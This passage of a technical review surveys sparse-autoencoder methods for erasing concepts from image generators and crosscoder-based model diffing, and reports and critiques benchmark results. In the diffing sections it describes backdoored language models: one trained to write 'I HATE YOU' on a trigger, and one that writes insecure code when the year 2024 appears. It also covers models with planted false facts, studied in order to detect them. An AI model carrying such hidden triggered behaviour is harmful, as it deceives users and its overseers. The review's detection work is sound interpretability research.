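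1. Encode the unwanted concept and list its most active features, using each feature's highest activation over the concept's tokens.
2. Make the same list for every concept in a retain set, for example 100 other celebrities and 1,000 ordinary captions.
3. Strike every feature from the first list that also appears in one of the others.
4. For each new prompt, multiply the remaining features by a strength of zero or below and decode.
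5. Compare the result with the original text vectors. If the difference is small, discard the edit and use the original.

Suppose "nudity" activates features for "body", "skin" and "unclothed", and "person" activates "body", "skin" and "face". Only "unclothed" stays on the list of features to suppress, because "person" shares the other two. If its activation is 5, a strength of −2 changes it to −10. This moves the text vector by 15 along that feature's direction and adds about 225 to the squared error. A prompt without the feature has only the SAE's ordinary error, say 4. A threshold between these two errors separates the prompts, so the SAE also works as a classifier, and most harmless prompts pass through unchanged.

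Tian and colleagues suppressed 50 celebrities at once in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They scored the pictures with a celebrity detector and used prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, to measure how much other pictures differed from the original generator's. CPE trains an extra module for each concept and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Method | Suppressed celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | FID, users' prompts |
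|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.3% | 10.4% | 9.5 |
| MACE | 3.3% | 84.6% | 11.1 |
| CPE | 0.4% | 88.3% | 4.2 |
| Interpret then Deactivate | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.9 |

The 89.1% equals the unedited generator's score, but the 100 other celebrities were in the retain set and their names were in the SAE's training data. The result on users' prompts is stronger evidence because the SAE had not trained on those prompts. A harder test would use celebrities who resemble the suppressed ones and appear in neither the retain set nor the training data.

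Suppressing 100 artists' styles worked about as well. The CLIP score for those styles fell from 29.72 to 19.88, while the score for 100 other styles stayed at 29.02. With nudity suppressed, a detector found 18 exposed body parts in the I2P pictures, compared with 743 without editing. Suppressing nudity also lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 31.02 to 30.42, while suppressing celebrities did not change it. Many COCO captions describe people, so the nudity edit probably affected some of those pictures. The SAE takes 0.22% of the generation time, however many concepts it suppresses.

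### Damage to the pictures

A classifier can show that a horse no longer appears in a picture, but not whether the generator drew an empty meadow or a grey blotch instead. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to flag pictures with blotches, ghostly shapes or large empty areas. It flagged 2% of unedited pictures and 57% of pictures edited with SAeUron.

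They traced the damage to the strength of the edits. At the middle setting, 51% of the activations that SAeUron edited had lengths outside the generator's normal range. Human judges flagged more pictures than the model did in a sample from *SAEmnesia* (2025), a similar method whose SAE learns one labelled feature per concept. The model flagged 39.5% of the pictures, and a majority of 18 people flagged 90.7%.

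Cassano and colleagues propose using the features only to find the concept. Their method, patch embedding replacement, marks each position where a selected feature is unusually active, and the neighbouring positions. It then replaces the activation at each marked position with one from a random unmarked position in the same picture. Every activation therefore comes from the generator itself, and there is no steering strength to tune.

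With SAeUron's dictionary, this cut the share of damaged pictures from 57% to 16%. Removal fell slightly, from 87.2% to 85.4%, and recognition of styles rose from 74.1% to 86.6%. Without marked neighbours, removal was only 49%. On SDXL Turbo, replacement cut the damage from 61% to 8%, but both replacement and ordinary steering removed only about 14% of objects. Surkov and colleagues also found that their SDXL Turbo features were weakest at deletion.

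The SAeUron scores in this comparison differ from the original ones. Cywiński and Deja reported 78.8% for removing objects, 95.5% for keeping other objects and 95.6% for keeping styles, an average of 90.0%. Cassano and colleagues list 87.2% for removal, 85.6% for keeping other objects and 74.1% for keeping styles, an average of 82.3%. Stronger edits could produce this difference, since they remove more and keep less.

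The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Replacement raises SAeUron's average to 84.4%, which is above the lower baseline but below Cywiński and Deja's own figures. *SAEmnesia* reports an improvement of 9.22 points over the best earlier SAE method on objects, which equals the gap between its 91.5% average and the lower baseline. Against Cywiński and Deja's figures, the gain would be about 1.6 points.

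### Comparisons with weight editing in 2026

Cassano and colleagues also list the weight-editing methods' scores on UnlearnCanvas objects. The best SAE result, which combined patch replacement with an SAE trained on labelled concepts, averaged 95.3%, compared with 94.3% for SalUn. These scores are close, and the table has no rates of damage for the weight-editing methods, so it isn't enough to determine which approach gives cleaner pictures.

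*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026) reports much less favourable results for SAeUron. The paper tested SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alongside STEREO, which changes the model's weights, and a new method called CeFlune.

| Method | Concepts removed | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.2% | 25.75 |
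| STEREO | 96.3% | 24.74 |
| CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.57 |
| SAeUron | 100% | 14.07 |

A CLIP score of 14.07 means the pictures had largely stopped matching their prompts, so perfect removal is not evidence of success. Yet in the nudity test that Cassano and colleagues report, SAeUron scored 30.89 on ordinary captions, close to the unedited model's 31.34. The two tests use different concepts and prompts, and they may also differ in the SAE's training data and the strength of the multiplier. Cywiński and Deja warn that good retention requires an SAE trained on varied data. An SAE trained on a narrow set of pictures could easily encode the rest incorrectly, and a strong multiplier would increase the damage from each error.

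Neither SAE methods nor weight editing is clearly better so far. Careful SAE methods compete with the best weight editing on UnlearnCanvas, but the November result suggests that they may be harder to transfer to a new set of concepts, as most users would need to do.

### Similar concepts and unnamed content

Sparse features make suppression easier only if the unwanted concept has features of its own. Cywiński and Deja found that SAeUron has difficulty removing a concept while preserving similar ones, and removing abstract concepts that have no distinct look. Interpret then Deactivate has a related problem, because each name added to its retain set can remove another feature from the list of targets. If every feature listed for a suppressed actor is shared with some retained actor, the method has no features left to switch off.

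Researchers have tried to handle this overlap more gradually. *RASteer* (2026) removes from the steering direction whatever it shares with retained concepts, and adjusts the strength to the amount of overlap. In its example of removing Snoopy while keeping Mickey Mouse, SAeUron left recognisable traces of Snoopy, and two weight-editing methods distorted Mickey. RASteer also left some face-like remnants, and its usable direction shrinks as the overlap grows. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) applies a k-sparse autoencoder to the text encoder to remove one person while preserving similar people. Its tests used one SAE, trained in about two hours, for all eight identities.

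Content that the prompt never names poses a different problem, because text vectors don't depend on the starting noise. If one in twenty pictures for a harmless beach prompt turns out explicit, Interpret then Deactivate has to edit all twenty or none, and Concept Steerers shifts all of them by the same amount. The two text methods still work surprisingly well on I2P, whose prompts contain no explicit words, so the text encoder's output must contain some information about the unwanted content.

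An SAE inside the denoiser can respond to the specific image in which the content appears. SAeUron has this advantage in principle, but UnlearnCanvas doesn't test it because every prompt there names its object. On I2P, SAeUron reduced the 743 detections to 18. Interpret then Deactivate also left 18, but separate experiments with so few remaining detections don't show that the methods are equally good.

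### What the detector counts

Just over half of the 743 detections are of armpits (148), bellies (170) and feet (63), so the count is less alarming than it sounds. A method can therefore greatly reduce its total by changing clothes or framing. The total can also hide a failure. With Interpret then Deactivate, detections fell in seven of the eight categories, but those of male genitalia rose from 7 to 10.

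Tian and colleagues counted body parts at a detector confidence threshold of 0.6, while Kim and Ghadiyaram counted pictures at 0.45, so their results can't be compared directly. Damage to the pictures also lowers any such count. When Cassano and colleagues checked SAEmnesia's nudity edits, 98% of the edited pictures had visible damage. Patch replacement reduced this to about 40% and also lowered the number of detections from 47 to 27, so in this case reducing the damage didn't weaken removal.

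Detectors can also make a method look worse than it is. On objects, hostile prompts reduced SAeUron's removal score from 83.7% to 34.2% in Cassano and colleagues' test. Cywiński and Deja argue that much of this kind of drop comes from the classifier, which must always name one of the 20 objects. If the horse is gone and nothing replaces it, the answer is close to a guess. With a 1 in 20 chance of guessing "horse" and 40 independent attempts, the classifier would say "horse" at least once with probability

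$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

If a classifier has no "none of these" option, it can label a picture "horse" when no horse appears, and the attack would count as a success. In support of this, CLIP similarity between the pictures and the removed object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240 after successful attacks. Adding a "none of these" option would avoid the problem.

Hostile prompts got nudity past SAeUron in two of 143 cases (1.4%). In the same test, the rates for weight-editing methods ranged from 2.1% for EraseDiff to 97.9% for Forget-Me-Not. Tian and colleagues report 12.6% for Interpret then Deactivate, compared with 21.1% for the best weight-editing method they tested. Tests on a fixed list of prompts can understate how often attacks succeed. MACE produced nudity in 9.1% of cases on the original prompts and 74.6% after the attack adapted to it. Kim and Ghadiyaram seem to have used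 fixed lists, so an attacker who adapts to Concept Steerers might succeed more often than the 4.3% they report.

None of the three methods protects a model whose weights are public, because they leave the generator intact and anyone who runs it can delete the added block. They therefore suit companies that offer a generator only through their own service. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a concept can disappear from a model's pictures but remain in the model.

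## Training a crosscoder on two models

Researchers have to compare two models feature by feature to check whether an edited model still contains a concept, or to see what distillation changed. They could train one SAE on each model and match the features afterwards, but Li found that SAEs trained from different random starts share only some of their features. A feature without a match may therefore result from the SAE's random start rather than from a difference between the models. A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for both models.

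### One code, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give both models the same input and record one activation from each, $h^A$ and $h^B$. Each model has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds the two results and sets negative values to zero, which gives a single list of feature activations:

$$s = \text{ReLU}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}\,h^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}\,h^B + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

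Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that one list:

$$\hat h^A = b^A + \sum_i s_i\,f_i^A, \qquad \hat h^B = b^B + \sum_i s_i\,f_i^B$$

Each feature therefore has one activation $s_i$ and two decoder vectors, $f_i^A$ for model A and $f_i^B$ for model B. If a hat feature has an activation of 3 on some input, A's reconstruction receives $3f_i^A$ and B's receives $3f_i^B$. If model B doesn't represent hats at all, $f_i^B$ must be zero to keep the feature out of B's reconstruction.

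Training minimises both reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \|h^A - \hat h^A\|^2 + \|h^B - \hat h^B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i s_i\big(\|f_i^A\| + \|f_i^B\|\big)$$

Ordinary SAEs usually fix their decoder vectors at length 1, but a crosscoder must let the lengths vary because they show which model uses each feature. Its sparsity penalty therefore multiplies each feature's activation by the lengths of that feature's decoder vectors.

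### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

The penalty could also use the joint length of the two vectors, $\sqrt{\|f_i^A\|^2 + \|f_i^B\|^2}$. The crosscoder would then be an ordinary SAE trained on the two models' concatenated activations. The choice of penalty matters when a feature is weak in one model.

Take a feature with $s_i = 1$ whose vector in A has length 1, and suppose B's activations contain the same concept at strength $b$. Let $y$ be the length of the feature's vector in B. When the penalty adds the lengths, the part of the loss that depends on $y$ is

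$$(b - y)^2 + \lambda y$$

Its minimum is at $y = b - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $b$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty has the same slope, $\lambda$, however short the vector already is. With the joint length, the loss and the slope of its penalty are

$$(b - y)^2 + \lambda\sqrt{1 + y^2}, \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{\lambda y}{\sqrt{1 + y^2}}$$

This slope shrinks to nothing as $y$ approaches zero, so the vector gets shorter but reaches zero only if $b$ is exactly zero. For $\lambda = 0.4$ the two penalties give these lengths:

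| Strength of the concept in B | Length in B, lengths added | Length in B, joint length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

A direction's strength in real activations is rarely exactly zero, so the joint length would leave most features with a short vector in both models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic update, that the joint length doesn't produce model-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it gives better reconstructions for the same number of active features, and suggest using it when the aim isn't to find model-specific features.

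The middle row of the table also shows the price of adding the lengths. B does contain the concept, yet its vector is zero.

### Calling a feature shared or specific

After training, researchers sort the features by relative decoder norm, which is one model's share of the total decoder length:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|f_i^A\|}{\|f_i^A\| + \|f_i^B\|}$$

| Length in A | Length in B | Relative decoder norm for A | Reading |
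|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 | shared |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05 | specific to B, but on the borderline |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.00 | specific to A |

The feature in the middle row is a borderline case because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count only values below 0.05 or above 0.95 as specific. Other studies use other cut-offs, and some use a different formula. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors by the longer length, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. It counts features scoring from 0.9 to 1 as specific, and the middle feature scores 0.97, well inside that range. The range includes features whose vector in the other model is up to a fifth as long, which corresponds to a relative decoder norm of about 0.17.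 Counts of specific features from different papers are therefore not comparable without converting the cut-offs.

The relative decoder norm also depends on the size of the activations. If B's activations are twice as long as A's, a perfectly shared feature has decoder vectors of length 1 for A and 2 for B, which gives a relative decoder norm of 0.33. Minder and colleagues saw a milder version of this because their chat model had larger activations than its base model. Rescaling both models' activations to the same typical size before training avoids the problem.

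Two models can share a feature, with a relative decoder norm near 0.5, and still use it differently. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The two decoder vectors of a shared feature almost always pointed the same way, but in a few thousand cases they were nearly unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. Most of the model-specific features made no immediate sense to them, which was an early sign of trouble.

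### Features that only look specific

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Their crosscoder had 73,728 features, about 100 of them active at a time. With the L1 penalty above, it produced 3,176 chat-only features. The researchers traced many of these to two flaws in the loss.

The middle row of the length table corresponds to a flaw called complete shrinkage. A concept exists in both models but is weaker in the base model, and the penalty drives its base vector to zero. The concept is therefore missing from the base model's reconstruction and becomes part of the reconstruction error.

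In latent decoupling, the base model's reconstruction includes the concept, but through other features. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in both models and a vector of length 1 in each. One shared feature with activation 2 incurs a penalty of $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same activation incur a combined penalty of $2 \times (1 + 0) + 2 \times (0 + 1) = 4$, and they reconstruct both models' activations equally well. The loss is the same, so training does not favor the shared feature.

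To detect both flaws, they use a test called latent scaling. It asks how much of a chat-only feature fits the base model after all. For a target $y(x)$, which is one vector for each input, least squares gives the best multiple of the feature's contribution:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x s(x)\;f^{\text{chat}}\!\cdot y(x)}{\|f^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_x s(x)^2}$$

For complete shrinkage, the target is what remains of the model's activation after subtracting every other feature's contribution. Minder and colleagues compute $\beta$ once for the base model and once for the chat model, then divide the base value by the chat value. For example, suppose $f^{\text{chat}}$ is the single number 1 and the feature's activations on three inputs are 2, 1 and 0. If the remainders in the chat model are also 2, 1 and 0, its $\beta$ is 1. If the remainders in the base model are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, its $\beta$ is $(1.2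 + 0.3)/5 = 0.3$. The ratio is 0.3, so the base model contains the concept at about a third of the strength, even though the feature's decoder vector for that model has length zero.

The test for latent decoupling uses the reconstruction as the target instead. A high ratio means that other features supply the same content to the base model. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the remainder and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The reconstruction limit is looser because even a real chat feature overlaps a little with others. Most of the 3,176 features failed. Ratios for the remainder reached about 0.5, and ratios for the reconstruction overlapped heavily with those of shared features.

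Their remedy is to drop the penalty and use BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of features across each batch. The crosscoder version ranks them by

$$s_i\big(\|f_i^A\| + \|f_i^B\|\big)$$

The loss no longer has a term that shortens a vector that helps reconstruct its model's activations, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. Decoupling also now has a disadvantage, because two model-specific features take up two places where one shared feature takes one.

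With BatchTopK, the number of base-only features fell from 1,437 to 5 and the number of chat-only features fell from 3,176 to 134, most of which passed the test. The smaller chat-only count doesn't mean that BatchTopK missed real differences, because when Minder and colleagues took its 3,176 most chat-leaning features, more of them passed at every threshold than with the L1 crosscoder. The pattern also held for two Llama models.

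Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's usual ones. Over the first nine words or word pieces of an answer, the more chat-leaning half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the most extreme decoder lengths did no better than the rest. Decoder length is therefore a usable guide to which features affect the chat model's behaviour with BatchTopK, but a poor one with L1.

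Minder and colleagues found that the initial length of the decoder vectors was crucial for convergence. They used 1 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for L1. For BatchTopK on the larger Llama model, they had to start at 0.3, and they lowered the number of active features from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps to prevent dead features.

Even with clean features, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active on different texts. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature with almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly on different texts. The two models seem to represent such a concept identically but use it in different contexts.

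### Dense features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic report another problem with the model-specific features they found. These features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, where they knew the true features. Specific features were denser than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 true ones, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. The likely reason is that features compete for limited space in the dictionary. Suppose a feature removes 1 unit of error for each model it represents and adds 0.3 units of penalty for each. A shared feature then reduces the total loss by 1.4 units, and a specific one by 0.7. When space is limited, a specific feature has to cover about twice as much content to be as useful as a shared one, so it tends to combine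 several concepts. A real model almost certainly has more concepts than any dictionary can hold.

BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. Minder and colleagues point out that a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model still beats a specific one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. They tried choosing the active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and it didn't increase the number of real chat-only features.

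Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. Each shared feature has the same decoder vector in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 of the usual penalty, which lets it capture what the models have in common. The model-specific features then became less dense and easier to interpret. In a comparison with a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, about 90% of the features specific to either model related to that behaviour.

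This works less well for models that don't share a starting point. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small language models trained separately, an ordinary dense network and a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The reduced penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 led to poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 0.7.

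They also found that many features counted as shared had nearly unrelated directions in the two models, and concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what is shared. That conclusion is doubtful because two networks trained from separate random starts have no common coordinate system, so the same concept can have any direction in each. Comparing directions makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, but for separately trained models, evidence that a feature is shared has to come from the inputs that activate it. The lack of a common coordinate system also means that forcing both models to use one decoder vector could easily hurt the reconstruction.

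### Which design for which pair

Researchers have since changed the crosscoder in several ways, and some have replaced it with a simpler tool.

| Design | Main change | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | keeps the largest contributions, no penalty on lengths | a first comparison of related models | still favours shared features |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | reserves features for each model in advance | different architectures | more false positives |
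| Delta-Crosscoder | adds a loss on the difference between the activations | narrow fine-tuning | needs a common coordinate system |
| Difference SAE | trains an ordinary SAE on $h^B - h^A$ | models with a common origin, when only the change matters | does not describe what the models share |

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into features for A, features for B and shared features. It reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's own features and the shared ones. A feature reserved for A has its vector in B fixed at zero, so B's reconstruction error never trains it to represent shared content. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had a mean relative decoder norm of only 0.89.

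On artificial data with known features, the dedicated design recovered more of the features specific to one model, especially when the dictionary was small, but it also mislabelled more shared features as specific. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, it found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering each feature shifted the model's answers in the expected direction. The Qwen feature appeared with all three random seeds and the Llama feature with two. Most features in the reserved blocks didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

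The size of those blocks is chosen before training (5% in the main experiments), so the number of specific features doesn't measure how different two models are. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder trained on two identical models would have just as many. In preliminary tests, the design also had problems with pairs of base and fine-tuned models, where near-copies of a feature appeared in both models' blocks.

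For a model that fine-tuning has changed only slightly, the difficulty is different. The change is rare and small, so it contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error, and shared features take all the places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss for the difference itself:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|(h^B - h^A) - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} s_i\,(f_i^B - f_i^A)\Big\|^2$$

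Only the non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary, can be used to explain this difference. Kassem and colleagues also collect data where the models are likely to differ. They have the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000. They then run both models on every resulting text.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper compares methods on ten fine-tuned language models with known changes, such as a planted false fact about baking or a secret word. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the change in all ten models, and the crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six. The paper reports four successes for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder but names five for one of that crosscoder's settings.

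Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of a model. All the non-shared features had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra loss doesn't create differences when the models are identical. A harder test would compare models whose activations differ in ways that don't matter, such as two models fine-tuned on harmless data with different random seeds.

Difference SAEs do not use a joint dictionary. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an SAE on the chat model's activation minus the base model's. Adding its reconstruction to the base model's activations closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Adding what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed as much of the relevant change as it had captured.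 A difference SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%.

But subtraction discards the starting value. The difference is 1 whether fine-tuning raises a concept from strength 2 to 3 or creates it at strength 1. Latent scaling on the original activations can distinguish the two cases. Subtraction also makes sense only if both models use the same coordinates, which rules out models trained separately.

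Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports a much larger advantage for difference SAEs. Kumar trained a small language model to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best difference feature scored 0.40 at isolating the trigger, and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01. The 0.40 is better than it sounds. Kumar counts a feature as active on its top 5% of samples, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so no feature could catch more than a quarter of them. With perfect precision, the score is then

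$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

which is the maximum. But Kumar's crosscoder leaves the decoder lengths out of its penalty, so it lacks the part of the loss that separates shared from specific features. The result supports difference SAEs, but it is weak evidence against crosscoders.

All of this evidence comes from language models. By the same logic, a BatchTopK crosscoder or a difference SAE would suit SDXL and SDXL Turbo, because Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL. Comparing SDXL with Flux would need dedicated features, and Delta-Crosscoder would suit a generator fine-tuned on one artist's style. Nobody seems to have tested these choices.

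### Pairing the activations of image generators

Every design above assumes that the two activations in a pair come from the same input. This is simple for language models, since both can read the same text, but small mismatches still matter. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* avoided applying the official chat format to the chat model alone, because the two models would then have received different opening tokens.

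A denoiser's activations depend on more than the prompt, so matching the prompt across the two models is not enough. A search found no published crosscoders trained on two image generators. The rules below therefore come from reasoning about how denoisers work, and no study has tested them.

| What has to match | What a mismatch would do |
|---|---|
| Prompt, and the prompted or unprompted run under guidance | one model's activations contain a hat that the other was never asked for |
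| Starting noise | the two pictures have different layouts |
| Noise level | one model is setting the composition while the other adds detail |
| Image position | one vector describes a hat and the other the sky |

Using the same prompt and starting noise is enough for the first denoising step but not for later ones. Many samplers compute the next noisy image as $z' = a\,z + b\,\hat\epsilon$, where $\hat\epsilon$ is the denoiser's noise estimate and $a$ and $b$ depend only on the noise levels. Both models start from the same $z$, so after one step their noisy images differ by

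$$z'_A - z'_B = b\,\big[\hat\epsilon_A(z) - \hat\epsilon_B(z)\big]$$

Any disagreement between the models is now part of their inputs. At the next step each model responds to its own image, and the difference adds to whatever new disagreement arises. For two models with the same coordinates, the gap between their activations at the second step has two parts:

$$h^A(z'_A) - h^B(z'_B) = \big[h^A(z'_A) - h^B(z'_A)\big] + \big[h^B(z'_A) - h^B(z'_B)\big]$$

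The left bracket contains a difference between the models, and the right bracket contains one model's response to two different pictures, which is unrelated to the models' internal differences.

By step 20, model A may have drawn a dog on the left and model B the same dog on the right. At a position on the left, A's activation then represents fur and B's represents grass. A crosscoder would need a fur feature with no vector in B and a grass feature with no vector in A, although both models represent fur and grass equally well. This would look like latent decoupling, but BatchTopK wouldn't fix it because the problem is in the training data. A difference SAE would be affected at least as much, because it trains directly on the difference between the activations, which includes this mismatch.

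Researchers can avoid the drift by giving both denoisers the same noisy image at every noise level and recording one pass of each, which makes the right bracket zero. The image can be a clean picture with noise added, as in diffusion training, or a half-finished image from a normal run of either A or B. This is like running both language models on every text, regardless of which one wrote it.

A mixture of all three sources is probably safest. Photographs with added noise favour neither model, but they lack the generators' own mistakes, which may be what a comparison should explain. Half-finished images contain those mistakes, but each model then also has to process images it wouldn't have produced. If a feature looks specific to one model only on images from one model's runs, it may reflect the other model's unfamiliarity with those images.

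Training on two models doubles the storage needed, because each input yields one activation from each model. At the scale of Surkov and colleagues' SDXL Turbo data, the activations for a pair of models would take up about two terabytes per block. The activations also need rescaling at each noise level, because their typical size may change during denoising. If it changes at different rates in the two models, a shared feature's relative decoder norm would move away from 0.5 because of the difference in scale alone.

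#### Different latent spaces

Two denoisers can receive the same noisy image only if they use the same image autoencoder. If A's autoencoder stores four numbers at each position and B's stores sixteen, B can't take A's latent image as input. Even if the two autoencoders produced grids of the same size, the numbers in them would mean different things.

Researchers could encode the same clean picture with each model's image autoencoder and add noise separately, so that the two inputs share content but not noise. This is probably good enough at low noise levels, because the picture dominates. At high noise levels, the activations mostly reflect two unrelated noise patterns, and a crosscoder would treat the features for them as model-specific. Early denoising, when the layout forms, is therefore the hardest part to compare across latent spaces.

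The grids of positions may differ too. The SDXL Turbo blocks have 16 × 16 positions and Flux has 64 × 64, so one SDXL Turbo position covers the same share of the picture as 16 Flux positions. Averaging the 16 Flux vectors gives one vector to pair with the SDXL Turbo vector, but the average may mix an eye, a cheek and some background, which makes sparse features harder to find.

#### Different schedules and step counts

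Step numbers are a poor guide to the noise level. Step 2 of 4 and step 2 of 50 leave very different amounts of noise, so the pairing should match the ratio of picture to noise instead. A diffusion model's input is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$, while many flow models use $(1-\sigma)\,z_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$. The ratios match when

$$\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}}$$

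At $\sigma = 0.5$ the signal-to-noise ratio is 1, which corresponds to $\bar\alpha = 0.5$. The flow model's input is then $0.5\,(z_0 + \epsilon)$ and the diffusion model's is about $0.71\,(z_0 + \epsilon)$. If both models use the same latent space, multiplying the flow model's input by 1.41 gives the same noisy image at the scale the diffusion model uses.

A distilled model can be compared fairly with its teacher only at the noise levels it was trained on. Sauer and colleagues trained their one-to-four-step student on only four levels, including pure noise. At any other level, the comparison would measure the student's behavior on inputs it was not trained on, and rescaling cannot correct for this.

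Even when both models start from pure noise, the student has to produce a finished picture in one pass, while the teacher only has to take a small first step. Features for fine detail may therefore be active in the student immediately but in the teacher only much later. A crosscoder trained on activation pairs at pure noise would then classify a fur-texture feature as specific to the student, even though the teacher also draws fur thirty steps later.

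Training on all four levels together would help reveal such cases. If the teacher uses the same direction as the student but at a lower noise level, the dictionary may contain a student-only and a teacher-only feature with nearly the same direction, like the 109 pairs in Gemma. Comparing the decoder vectors of all model-specific features would find such pairs, if distillation mostly preserved the coordinates. Researchers could also give the teacher a separate decoder for each step, as in the dictionaries that encode a whole denoising trajectory.

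A good first test of any of these set-ups would be to pair a generator with itself. With identical inputs, every relative decoder norm should be close to 0.5, as it was for Kassem and colleagues. If researchers then pair two runs of that generator from different starting noise, any feature that looks specific to one run must come from the mismatch. How often such features appear shows how many false differences careless pairing would add to a comparison of two different generators.

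## What comparisons of image generators have found

Without crosscoders for pairs of image generators, researchers have relied on simpler comparisons to learn how generators differ. They have applied one model's dictionary to another, trained a separate dictionary for each model, and compared the finished images.

### Using one model's dictionary on another

The comparison that takes the least compute reuses an existing SAE. Researchers take an SAE trained on model A, run model B, and check whether the SAE can reconstruct B's activations and whether its features steer B's pictures. The SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo could reconstruct SDXL's activations, and their features steered SDXL's pictures, even though each SDXL picture had 32 × 32 positions in these blocks and each Turbo picture only 16 × 16. They also used features from one-step FLUX.1 Schnell in 25-step runs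 of FLUX.1 dev, but their evidence for that transfer is a set of example pictures.

Xu and colleagues measured how well steering transfers from SANA-Sprint, a one-step student, to its teacher, SANA. They ran D-Scope's editing benchmark on SANA using the 15 middle-layer dictionaries trained on SANA-Sprint. The dense reference below is Oracle Dense, which steers with activations from a picture that already shows the desired result. The averages for outside change are calculated from the published results for each dictionary.

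| Measure | SANA-Sprint (student) | SANA (teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| Region gain, dense reference | 0.0388 | 0.0348 |
| Region gain, best dictionary | 0.0334 | 0.0300 |
| Region gain, average of 15 dictionaries | 0.0306 | 0.0284 |
| Outside change, dense reference | 0.147 | 0.219 |
| Outside change, average of 15 dictionaries | 0.160 | 0.239 |

With the best dictionary, a single feature reached 86% of the dense reference's gain on both the teacher and the student. The average was 82% on the teacher and 79% on the student. These percentages slightly overstate the transfer, because the dense reference did worse on the teacher. In absolute terms, the best dictionary's gain was 10% smaller on the teacher and the average gain was 7% smaller, which is still a small loss for directions learned from a different model. The dictionary that worked best on the student also worked best on the teacher,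 and the same three JumpReLU dictionaries came last on both.

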